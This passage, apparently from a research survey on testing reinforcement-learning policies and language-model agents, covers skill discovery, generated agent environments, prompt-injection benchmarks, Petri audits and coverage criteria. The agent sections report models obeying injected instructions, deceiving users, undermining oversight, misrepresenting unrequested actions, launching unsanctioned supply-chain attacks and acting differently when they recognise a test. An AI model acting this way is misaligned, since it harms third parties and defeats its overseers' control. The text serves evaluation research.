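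The attackers also adapted to the defences. After the defender added limits on speed and drift, one attacker falsified the robot's progress slowly enough to stay below the speed limit. These attackers can tamper with sensors and commands, which an ordinary opponent in a shared environment can't do. Assigning roles ensures that the search covers several kinds of attack, but someone or something has to think of the roles first, and probably no one would have thought of the gift attack.

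## Testing policies that were pretrained without a task

An adversarial policy earns its reward when the target loses, so someone first has to define losing. A policy pretrained without a task has no such definition, so the tester can't use failure predicates or regret. The tester instead has to find out what the policy can do and then decide which behaviours are a problem.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

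Skill discovery trains one policy to behave differently for each value of an extra input, the skill code z. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN. It draws a code at random for each episode, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to infer the code from the states the agent visits. The agent and the discriminator work together to maximise

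I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S) = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z],

where S, A and Z are the state, action and code, I is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) and H is entropy (how unpredictable a variable is). The terms on the right have simple meanings:

- H[Z] is largest when training uses all the codes equally often, which DIAYN guarantees by drawing them uniformly.
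- −H[Z | S] is largest when the state gives away the code.
- H[A | S, Z] is largest when each skill acts as randomly as possible. This pushes skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly close to another one would soon look like it.

The agent's reward for visiting state s is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where z is the code for the agent's current skill, q(z | s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability of that code in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator gives every code the same probability, 3.2 if it gives the right code a 50% probability and 3.9 if it gives the right code 100%.

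This objective does not take usefulness or safety into account. A simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, learned to run in both directions, but also to do flips and fall over. Eysenbach and colleagues then scored each skill on rewards the policy had not received in training. On the standard running reward, the skills for running in place, flopping onto the robot's nose and doing backflips all scored about −100, so that reward does not help to tell them apart.

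Skills that a discriminator can tell apart may look much the same to a person. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) tried METRA, a newer skill-discovery method, on a simulated humanoid in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. In every run the humanoid learned only to fall down and lie still in different positions, although METRA had optimised its diversity objective well. When the researchers restricted the diversity measure to pelvis velocity, the humanoid learned to move in different directions.

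### Turning a request into a code

In a behavioural foundation model, z encodes the behaviour the user requests. The user supplies a reward function, a goal pose or a recorded motion, and a formula converts it into a z that should produce the behaviour without further training. Tirinzoni and colleagues built such a model, Meta Motivo, for the humanoid. It learned from practice in the simulator and from 8,902 unlabelled motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours of motion. *OMG* (2026) describes a second humanoid model, BFM-Zero, that uses the same approach.

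The approach, called forward-backward representations, learns two functions. B(s′) describes a state s′ with d numbers. F(s, a, z), also d numbers, predicts where the policy for z will go after taking action a in state s. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written FᵀB, approximates how often the policy will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. Later visits count for less. The value of an action is the sum of future visits times reward. If ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data, then

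Q(s, a) ≈ Σ ρ(s′) · F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) · r(s′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r, where z_r = Σ ρ(s′) · B(s′) · r(s′).

F can be moved outside the sum because it doesn't depend on s′. All the information about the reward is now in z_r, and the policy takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r. The user can request a goal state g by setting z to B(g), or a motion by setting z to the average of B over the motion's frames.

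Since z has only d numbers, many different rewards produce the same z. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* that these models are near-optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of their state features. As a result, a safety instruction can have no effect. Suppose a user requests walking, with a penalty for heavy footfalls. If the penalty is uncorrelated with every feature in B, it adds nothing to z, and the humanoid walks exactly as it would without the penalty.

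### Policies that set their own goals

Some policies have no code to vary. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) pretrains a gridworld policy on goals that the training system generates. A second agent searches for states that are hard for the main policy to reach, a network predicts how hard each one is, and the main policy trains on goals of intermediate difficulty. A goal counts as hard only if the policy still fails after several episodes of practice. The policy is not given the goal, so it has to infer it from the rewards it received in earlier episodes.

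The policy's behaviour therefore depends on its history as well as its surroundings. In Pappalardo's tests, the average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes, so a tester who stops after one episode may miss much of what the policy can do.

Its abilities also depend on how the developer defined a goal. In one version, a goal was a certain number of each kind of object in the grid. In another, it was an exact layout of the grid and the agent's position. On a task that required unlocking a door, the first version had an average return of 0.75 after 20 episodes of practice, compared with 0.02 for the second. In a large empty room, the second version did better on average (0.53 against 0.23), though results varied widely between training runs. Tests run only in empty rooms would not have shown that the first policy could open locked doors.

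### Surveying the repertoire

For a policy with a code, a survey could go as follows:

1. Run every code if the list is short. Otherwise, mix random codes with codes computed from rewards, goals and motions.
2. Run each code from several starting states and in several environments, switching codes partway through some runs.
3. Summarise each run with a behaviour descriptor and store it in an archive, as MAP-Elites does, then make small changes to the stored codes and environments.
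4. Check every run for harm and for novelty, using measurements that the descriptor leaves out.
5. Rerun whatever the checks flag.

Researchers have used most of these steps separately, usually to evaluate a training method.

The environment matters because a swinging arm is harmless in an empty room but can hurt a person standing nearby. Meta Motivo senses only its own body, and its developers removed recordings that involved objects, so their tests can't show what its movements would do in a furnished room. Testing 50 skills in 100 environments, five times each, takes 25,000 runs. That is about 14 hours on one machine at two seconds per run, which is roughly how long a 300-step Meta Motivo run takes. Doing the same with 10,000 codes would take 116 days. A tester could save time by grouping the codes by their behaviour in an empty room and testing one from each group in the other environments,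 but codes that look alike in an empty room may behave differently near an obstacle.

Switching between codes adds more combinations, with 2,450 ordered pairs for 50 skills. Tirinzoni and colleagues ran 10,000 sequences in which one random code controlled the humanoid for 200 steps before another took over. They recorded which motions the two halves resembled, but not whether anything went wrong at the switch.

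### Fifty skills or a 256-dimensional code

A person could watch one recording of each of 50 skills in an afternoon, so automation adds little until the tester varies the environment. Meta Motivo's codes can't be listed. They lie on the surface of a sphere in 256 dimensions. The chance that a uniformly random code falls within an angle θ of a given vector, for θ up to 90°, is the share of the surface taken up by the cap around that vector:

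P(θ) = ½ · I_x((d − 1)/2, ½), with x = sin²θ.

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistics software can compute. The table compares an ordinary sphere with METRA's 16-dimensional code and Meta Motivo's code.

| Within | 3 dimensions | 16 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75° | 37% | 16% | 1 in 75,000 |
| 60° | 25% | 2% | 6 in 10¹⁸ |
| 45° | 15% | 0.08% | about 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

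In 256 dimensions, nearly every random code is almost at right angles to whichever code the tester is looking for. The cosine of the angle between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√256 = 1/16, so an angle of 60°, which has a cosine of 0.5, is eight standard deviations from the average.

This matters only if the behaviour needs a code close to one particular vector. If a cosine above 0.1 with that vector is enough, about 5% of random codes will produce the behaviour. Tirinzoni and colleagues' data suggest that many behaviours in Meta Motivo are this easy to reach. They ran 100,000 pairs of random codes and measured the earth mover's distance between each pair's runs, which is roughly the effort needed to rearrange one run's states into the other's. They counted runs more than 4.5 apart as different behaviours. The average distance was 4.70, barely above this threshold, so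 many pairs of unrelated codes presumably produced similar behaviour. But the average doesn't show how easy rare behaviours are to reach, and those may well need a precise code.

Uniform sampling also differs from normal use, where users get their codes from requests. When the researchers trained the model on uniformly random codes alone, it did much worse on every kind of test. Codes computed from requests may fall in small regions that a uniform sample misses, so the survey should include them too. A shorter code would make sampling easier but reduce what the policy can learn. With codes of 32 or 64 numbers, the humanoid never learned some of the hardest movements, such as cartwheels and backflips.

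Guided search is more likely than random sampling to find hidden behaviours because behaviour tends to change smoothly with the code. When Tirinzoni and colleagues blended the codes for running and for raising the left hand, the humanoid often did both. A search could therefore start with the code from a slightly worrying test and change it in small steps, as long as the harm score also changes gradually.

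### Checks that don't need a task

The simplest harm check is a physical limit, such as a maximum contact force or an area the robot must not enter. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) used forbidden areas in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, a study that comes close to an audit. They sampled 2,000 skills from policies trained in a simple room with four hazardous areas, measured how much of the room the skills covered and scored their safety separately. Skills from LSD, a method that encourages large movements, covered the whole room without avoiding the hazards.

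The researchers then trained a controller to reach goals by choosing among the skills. With LSD's skills, it reached 99.5% of goals with an average safety cost of 12.0. With skills from their own method, which also learns from human preferences, it reached 98.5% with an average safety cost of 6.7. A test that measured only success would have scored LSD's skills slightly higher, even though they were more dangerous.

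A low harm score can also mean that a policy does very little. On three of the more complex robots, LSD failed to learn useful skills and so had low harm scores. Harm scores therefore need an accompanying measure of coverage. The study measured how often skills ran into hazards that were known in advance, and didn't look for others.

People can supply the harm check when nobody can write it as a formula. Hussonnois and colleagues trained a model of their own preferences on 1,400 comparisons between pairs of runs, which took them an hour. Skills trained with this model were about as good as those trained with the exact safety score, though the results were noisier. In a separate experiment with only 40 simulated comparisons, their method produced skills no safer than LSD's. A tester could use such a model to score sampled runs, but its scores would be unreliable for behaviour unlike anything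 in the comparisons.

A novelty check needs a list of expected behaviours, and the training recordings are a poor one for Meta Motivo. Tirinzoni and colleagues ran 10,000 random codes for 200 steps each and compared every run with all the recordings. Most runs had no very close match, whereas runs from two earlier models stayed much closer to the recordings. The comparison doesn't show what the humanoid was doing in the unmatched runs, so an obvious next step is to watch a sample of them. Many would probably be clumsy versions of ordinary movements. A novelty check based on the recordings would also miss a dangerous kick if the recordings included one.

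Behavioural foundation models also let a tester request a harmful behaviour directly. To find out whether the humanoid can climb out of an enclosure, the tester writes a reward for getting its head above the fence and runs the resulting code. Computing and running the code takes about 12 seconds, so 100 requests would take 20 minutes. Success shows that the humanoid can climb out, but failure is inconclusive because the formula may have picked the wrong code. For example, Meta Motivo never reached one goal pose, lying on its front, though agents trained only for that pose reached it every time. Searching the codes for runs that end close to the pose would show whether the ability is missing or just hard to request.

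With DIAYN, a tester can use the discriminator to find the skill most likely to have produced a recorded movement. Eysenbach and colleagues used this method to match recordings of standing upright, flipping and falling face first, but it did not work for a handstand.

### Which earlier results still apply

Audits of these policies for unwanted skills seem to be rare. The experiments above don't show how many harmful skills an automated search found that a person sampling codes by hand would have missed, so there is little evidence of how much automation adds.

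Some lessons from task-trained policies still hold. The calculation for missed behaviours is the same, except that p is now the share of sampled codes and environments that produce the behaviour. Flagged runs still need repeating, and a poor descriptor can still hide important differences. Regret can be measured again whenever a user specifies a reward, because the reward defines a temporary task. On 45 such tasks, Meta Motivo earned on average 61% of the reward that agents trained separately for each task earned. But regret only measures how well the policy does what a user requested, so it doesn't reveal abilities that nobody requested.

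The speed-ups from failure predictors and fuzzers are much less likely to carry over, because they came from searches with a clear failure to look for. A tester could instead train a predictor or an opponent on a harm score, but old training logs may be misleading because the same code can produce different behaviour as training continues. A code can also produce different behaviour in another trained policy, so a tester who finds a dangerous skill should save the motion as well as the code. The next version of a behavioural foundation model can convert that motion into its own code, which gives the tester a specific case to try.

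## Testing language-model agents in generated environments

A language model receives its request in words, whereas a behavioural foundation model receives a list of numbers. With tools, a language model can respond by editing files, sending emails or running commands. Developers pretrain language models on huge amounts of text without a task reward, which gives the models a very large repertoire of behaviours, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. All the models in the experiments below have had this further training, so the results are weak evidence about policies that have had only pretraining.

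A test case for a language-model agent is a simulated workplace, with instructions, files, tools and sometimes a user who replies. Building one by hand takes hours, so researchers now have language models write them. This makes the range of possible tests harder to describe. A tester can specify exactly which mazes a maze generator can produce, but the range of generated workplaces depends on what the language model tends to write when asked for one.

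### From a sentence to a workplace

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, generate workplaces for agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use files, web services and a command line. They define an environment as E = (P, M, C):

- P is the task, written in ordinary language.
- M is the set of tools the agent can call, together with a log of every call and its result.
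- C is a list of checks cᵢ, each giving a value from 0 to 1, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1.

The basic score of a run is Σ wᵢ · cᵢ. The services are small mock databases, most of them already in a library, so the language model mainly has to write the task, the data and the checks. The generator doesn't have to work out how every possible action would change the workplace.

Suppose a tester asks for a task in which the agent books a meeting with a colleague without emailing anyone outside the company. Three modules handle the request:

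1. The parser splits it into actions (book the meeting), objects (the calendar and the colleague's details) and constraints (no outside email).
2. The generator writes the task and the checks, chooses the tools and fills the mock services with data. If the library has no calendar service, the generator writes one, tests it and asks the user to confirm it.
3. The validator checks that the environment is well formed, that it covers everything on the parser's list and that the task is possible. It would reject an environment with no calendar tool, or one that never checks for outside emails. The system retries up to three times, then discards the task.

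The agent works in an isolated container with no internet access. A quarter of its calls to the services fail at random to test how well it recovers. Scoring relies on the services' log, so the agent gets no credit for merely claiming to have booked a meeting. Any forbidden action reduces the score to zero. A tester looking for hidden behaviour should record these actions separately, because a zero doesn't show what the agent did.

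Li and colleagues made 1,040 environments for about $80 and rated them at least as clear and coherent as hand-built ones. To check that a task is possible, they make a single call to a language model, which looks for problems such as a request for tomorrow's emails. This check is weaker than running a second policy or a path-finding program because nothing has to complete the task, so some failures may come from the environment rather than the agent. A language model can also determine up to 55% of each score. The researchers set this cap to keep most of the score deterministic, but it still allows the model to determine more than half.

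The safety checks cover only the actions that the generator listed as forbidden. The log is more useful for finding unrequested behaviour, because a tester can compare it with the calls the task required and examine any extra ones.

The results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In tests of eight harnesses, the best scored 15.7 percentage points higher than a basic setup. The target policy is therefore the model and its harness together, and a model that shows no hidden behaviour with one harness may still show some with another.

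### Hostile instructions in ordinary material

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read while doing its task, such as an email or a database comment. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates both the environment and the attack. A language model writes each environment as a program, so the tools follow fixed rules. If a language model instead improvised the tools' replies, repeated runs of the same case could differ for reasons unrelated to the agent being tested.

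ToolHazard places attacks in free-text fields that one tool can write to and another can read. It runs an agent on the harmless task and keeps only the fields that the agent reads. An attacker model then writes an instruction for one of those fields, using one of six standard formats. Afterwards, generated programs check from the environment's final state whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

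The test suite has 87 tasks in 28 environments, with 512 tools. Tasks take about 16 steps on average. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in four of the six formats, using the paper's names for them.

| | Basic combined | Important template | Reasoning criteria | Tool selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 51% | 45% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 23% | 63% | 33% |
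| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1% | 73% | 40% | 73% |

A tester who used only the basic format would have found about one successful attack on GPT-5 and might have declared it secure. The ranking of these four models also changes with the format. GPT-4.1 was the hardest to attack with "reasoning criteria" and the easiest with "tool selection". The rates are a poor guide to newer models. For example, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

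Checks on the final state can miss actions that leave no trace there, such as reading a private file. The oracle in *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole run, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and determines whether the agent triggered the risk, refused, evaded the request or asked for clarification.

ASEval starts from harmless multi-turn conversations. A group of language models writes candidates for each combination of work type (such as code development or document review) and risk type (such as leaking data). The system runs each candidate's setup to make sure it works, and removes near-duplicates. It then adds an attack, using either known injection techniques or new ones designed for agents. One group of the new techniques spreads a harmful goal over several turns so that no single message looks dangerous.

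Ma and colleagues ran the resulting 2,254 test cases on 11 models in OpenClaw. On average, the known techniques triggered the intended risk 22.9% of the time and the new ones 47.4%. People came up with the new techniques, and the automated system then applied them across many kinds of work. The higher rate is therefore evidence that applying good human ideas at scale works, but it doesn't show that the system would find such ideas by itself.

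The experiment used more than 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is over 800,000 tokens per run if each model ran every case once. Rerunning every finding 20 times takes almost no compute in CartPole, but it would be a serious expense here.

### Rainbow Teaming: a grid of prompts

ToolHazard's results differ between formats, which is a good reason to keep several kinds of attack even if one works best overall. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that Samvelyan covers in his thesis, maintains this variety by applying MAP-Elites to prompts. It stores them in a grid, with the type of harm, such as fraud, on one axis and the style of attack, such as role play, on the other. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell.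 The method keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer.

MADRID could read the ball's position directly from the test case. In Rainbow Teaming, a prompt is rewritten to fit a given type of harm and style, but the result may not match them. The prompts in a full grid can therefore be less varied than their labels. People also choose the axes, so a harm that fits none of the categories has no cell of its own.

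Each test case in the original method is a single prompt. Two years later, ASEval uses whole workplaces and conversations to cover a similar grid of work and risks, but it removes duplicates within each cell instead of making test cases compete. Lack of variety is still a problem for attackers that learn only from reward. GPT-Red, for example, tends to converge on a few strategies.

### An auditor that improvises

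Injection tests measure whether an agent obeys an attacker. An agent could resist every injection and still do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that looks for a wider range of behaviour by having one language model, the auditor, build the workplace during the conversation. An audit works as follows:

1. A person writes a seed instruction that describes the situation and what to look for. In one example, the auditor plays a partner at a wealth-management firm, and the target finds a file saying that the firm will soon push all its clients into risky investments.
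2. The auditor writes the target's instructions, invents its tools and plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
3. If the conversation is going nowhere, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. It can also write the beginning of the target's reply.
4. A judge model picks out important passages from the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
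5. People read the most interesting transcripts and revise the seeds.

With rollback, the auditor gets several chances to bring out a behaviour. If the target shows the behaviour in 5% of attempts and the auditor tries ten branches, there is a 40% chance that it will appear in at least one. The tester has to replay the conversation many times from the branching point to measure how often the behaviour happens.

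The main advantage is speed. Anthropic reports that one test took more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri. The tool still depends on people for ideas, because the models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, though good at varying ones they were given.

### What the audits found

Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Each of five models served as both auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Some targets deceived users, undermined oversight or helped with harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for unprompted deception of users, followed closely by Grok 4 and Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had roughly equal scores and did best on most dimensions.

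Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 seeds and tests newer models, of which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the user asked. These scores are useful for comparing models on the same seeds, but they aren't failure rates. Most seeds don't target a particular behaviour, so adding seeds that do would raise the average even if the model didn't change.

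In the most informative experiment, researchers gave models routine work in fictional companies and placed evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders. After reading transcripts from one model, the researchers chose four factors that might affect reporting and varied them one at a time across several models. Reporting was more common when the model acted autonomously and when senior managers were involved. Some models also tried to report harmless activity, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, though less often.

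Removing the wrongdoing from the scenario works like a metamorphic test, since it should also remove the reason to report it. Some reports remained, which Anthropic takes as support for the idea that models sometimes treat the scenario as a story and play a role in it. People chose the factors to vary, and Petri made the variations quick to run.

With 111 seeds and five transcripts per seed, Petri covers many situations thinly. A behaviour that appears in 1% of runs of one scenario has only about a 5% chance of showing up in five runs. Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth. Anthropic has integrated Bloom into Petri 3.0. It has also handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the results as neutral, which matters because Petri tests Anthropic's own models among others.

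### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

Past incidents can also supply ideas for scenarios. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the pre-release model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The first two rates would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, and a gap that size would be unlikely to arise by chance.

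AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the rates describe the model rather than the product customers use. The simulation's replies may also have contributed to the attacks. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated message to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have said no. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, so unclear instructions don't fully explain the attacks.

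Completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked models to break into a simulated company network. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Sol's lower rate of unrequested attacks may therefore partly reflect attempts that failed. Counting attempts and completed attacks separately would help distinguish a weaker tendency to attack from a lack of skill.

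In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This is compatible with AISI's result because a new model can be safer on average but more dangerous in particular situations. OpenAI's simulation comes closer to measuring p, the average failure rate over ordinary work, while AISI measured f(x) for a few situations chosen because something might go wrong.

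During a routine cyber evaluation, agents also took unsanctioned action outside simulations, against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 cases of out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 cases, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. The tasks were too different from the simulated ones for these numbers to confirm the simulated rates, but the cases show that unrequested action isn't just a product of artificial surroundings.

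A simulation based on past incidents tests for behaviour that people already know about. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

### When the model recognises the test

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra result, since the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real and behaved differently as a result. Such signs are hard to remove. In another AISI experiment, an OpenClaw agent in an isolated environment identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite the researchers' precautions. Some of Petri's early transcripts contained messages dated 2024, which a model with more recent training data could recognise as out of date.

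Petri 2.0 tries to reduce these clues in two ways. A classifier reviews each message from the auditor and asks for a rewrite if it looks implausible, and people have revised the seeds to add concrete background. The researchers measured how much each change reduced signs that the target recognised the test. The figures are median reductions for Claude models:

| Change | Reduction in signs of recognition |
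|---|---|
| Revised seeds | 21.7% |
| Classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

The model still said it was in a test about half as often as before, and these figures leave out cases where it recognised the test without saying so. Anthropic expects unstated recognition to fall too but has no concrete evidence of how much. Some clues also have to stay. For example, a seed about misuse of authority must give the target unusual authority, which may itself look suspicious.

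Making tests more realistic can also hide the behaviour they are meant to reveal. After the changes, several models took fewer unrequested actions, but the researchers found in the transcripts that some had missed or ignored the opportunity, which now came later and among ordinary material. A lower score could therefore mean that the model behaved well or that it never opened the relevant file. To tell these apart, a tester can record whether the model encountered the opportunity and calculate the rate of unrequested actions only for runs in which it did.

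Recognising a test can bias the results in either direction. A model may behave better because it has noticed the test, which makes it look safer than it is. But if it treats the scenario as fiction, as the reports about clean water suggest, it may do things it wouldn't do in real work. A tester who knows only that the model recognised the test can't tell which way to correct the score.

Meridian Labs' *Dish* runs the target inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with that tool's own instructions and functions. A tester can supply a real code repository, so the target reads real files instead of text invented by the auditor. This setup removes many artificial details, but only for coding work, and the auditor still plays the user.

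A realistic environment can still contain mistakes. Help Net Security reports that a badly configured router in the simulated company network let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Specialists helped design that network, so a workplace that a language model writes for 8 cents will probably have more such shortcuts.

### Auditors with habits, judges with biases

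Petri's auditors used "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, used "consciousness" 107 times as often, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some of this comes from the seeds, one of which requests a Socratic dialogue about ethics. But an auditor that repeats the same themes will bring out a narrower range of the target's behaviour than the number of transcripts suggests, and its phrasing may reveal to the target that it is being tested. Some auditors were also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%.

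Anthropic checked its judges mainly by comparing them with one another. When the same model scored a set of transcripts twice, the correlation between its scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. The judge o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower misalignment scores than the other judges did. Using several judges reduces such biases but won't reveal a behaviour that all of them miss. Models with planted behaviours provide a more direct check, because the tester knows what the judge should find.

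Ma and colleagues compared ASEval's oracle with human labels and report an F1 score of 93.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged runs that are real findings, with recall, the share of real findings that the oracle flags. The score is high, but precision falls when the behaviour is rare. If precision and recall are both 93.2% on a sample where 47% of runs trigger the risk, the oracle flags about 6% of the harmless runs. With the same error rates on 10,000 runs that include only 100 real findings, it would flag 93 of the real findings and about 600 harmless runs. Someone would have to read nearly 700 transcripts to find the 93, and the other seven would be among the roughly 9,300 unflagged runs.

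## Coverage criteria for learned policies

The number of tests in a suite is a poor guide to how much of a policy's behaviour they exercise, and so is the number of crashes they find. A coverage criterion measures thoroughness more directly. It lists what tests should exercise and reports the fraction exercised:

coverage = items that at least one test exercises / all items on the list.

Coverage of ordinary software is often measured in lines of code. If a program contains a rule to brake when an obstacle is closer than five metres, and no test gets that close, the coverage report shows that the braking line never ran. A neural network has no such line because it puts every input through the same multiplications and additions, and its learned numbers determine whether the car brakes. A single test can therefore run all the network's code. *DeepXplore* (2017) compared lines of code with active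 neurons, using ten random inputs for each network, and found neurons a much better measure of thoroughness. Code coverage remains useful for the ordinary software around a policy, such as the simulator and the oracle.

### Neurons and layers

Neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced, counts a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold t:

NC(T) = |{n in N : a_n(x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

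where T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons and a_n(x) is the output of neuron n on input x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage in ordinary programs. The result depends heavily on t. If three neurons reach at most 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, coverage is 100% with t at 0.25 and 33% with t at 0.75.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, review 89 papers, many of which propose finer versions:

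- k-multisection coverage takes the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training and divides it into k equal sections. It reports the fraction of all k·|N| sections that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage reports how often tests push neurons outside their training range, as a share of the neurons.
- Top-k pattern coverage counts the different combinations of the k most active neurons in a layer. It has no clear upper limit, so the result is a count rather than a percentage.

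Criteria that treat neurons separately miss combinations. Suppose a policy swerves only when neurons A and B are both active. If one test activates A and another activates B, both neurons are covered, but the policy has never swerved. Pattern criteria can detect the missing combination, but a layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) patterns of active and inactive neurons, too many to test them all.

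Policies also receive a new input at every step. A 300-step run gives the network 300 inputs, so a handful of ordinary runs may activate most of the neurons without the policy doing anything unusual.

### Abstract states

An abstract state is a group of states that the tester treats as the same. The simplest way to form groups is to divide each variable into ranges, which gives a grid. Coverage is then the number of cells visited divided by the number the policy could visit.

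A world of 10 by 10 squares where the agent can face in four directions has 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 abstract states. If the policy observes only its square and heading, has no memory and never acts at random, a suite that visits all 400 shows what it does in every situation. But many policies have a memory. Pappalardo's gridworld policy, for example, infers its goal from rewards in earlier episodes. A tester could run such a policy for one step from each of the 400 states and report 100% coverage without giving it a history to react to. If its behaviour also depends on whether it has passed a certain square, there are 800 situations to test, and if it depends on ten such yes-or-no facts, there are 409,600.

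Grids become unmanageable with more than a few variables, for the same reason that behaviour descriptors have to be short. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) projects the states onto a lower-dimensional space, then measures how much of that space they occupy. The paper measures the coverage of training, but a tester could apply the same calculation to a test suite. States that differ only in what the projection leaves out share a cell, so a projection that keeps a robot's position but drops its tilt can't distinguish walking from falling over.

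States can also be grouped by how the policy values its actions, as Zolfagharian and colleagues do in STARLA. Write Q(s, a) for the policy's estimate of future reward after taking action a in state s. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a,

where d is the width of a band and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With d = 5, a state whose two actions have values of 12 and 18 belongs with one whose values are 14 and 16, because both fall into bands 3 and 4. Zolfagharian and colleagues reason that the agent perceives such states as the same. That makes sense for their search, but it is risky as a coverage criterion. A driving policy that never learned to notice stop signs will give its actions the same values with and without a sign. The two situations then share an abstract state, and a suite without a single stop sign can reach full coverage.

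Density models, such as the one in MDPFuzz, estimate how common a run is among earlier ones. They can flag a run as novel, but without cells to count, they can't give a coverage percentage. Surprise coverage measures how far the network's activations on each input are from those on the training data, divides the range of distances into equal buckets, and reports the percentage of buckets that contain a test. However, inputs can be equally unusual for unrelated reasons. A foggy road and a fallen tree may land in the same bucket, and testing either one would then cover it.

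### Actions and sequences

State coverage records where the policy went but not what it did there. Among the criteria that Guo and colleagues describe is one by Shi and colleagues (2024) that counts combinations of states and actions:

state–action coverage = different state–action pairs in the tests / (number of states × number of actions).

The gridworld has 400 states and three actions, which gives 1,200 state-action pairs. A deterministic policy without memory takes only one action in each state, so it can cover at most 400 pairs, or a third of the total, however thorough the test suite is.

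Sequence coverage counts the distinct sequences of actions a policy produces. It can reveal that a policy sometimes alternates between turning left and right for ten steps, which a count of single actions would not show. With three actions, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of length five and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of length ten. The policy may never produce most of these, so the number of sequences found is more useful than the percentage.

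Recurrent networks carry a memory from one step to the next. DeepStellar, a 2019 tool that Guo and colleagues cover, groups the contents of that memory into abstract states, then measures how many of those states and the transitions between them the tests reach. This handles the history problem in the gridworld better, because two visits to the same square can count separately if the memory differs. But DeepStellar takes its list of transitions from training, so the list omits any that never occurred there.

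### Combinations of environment parameters

A tester can measure the coverage of environment parameters before running the policy at all. Suppose a test case has n parameters with v possible values each. The t-way coverage of a suite is

combinations of t values that appear in the suite / (C(n, t) · vᵗ),

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters out of n.

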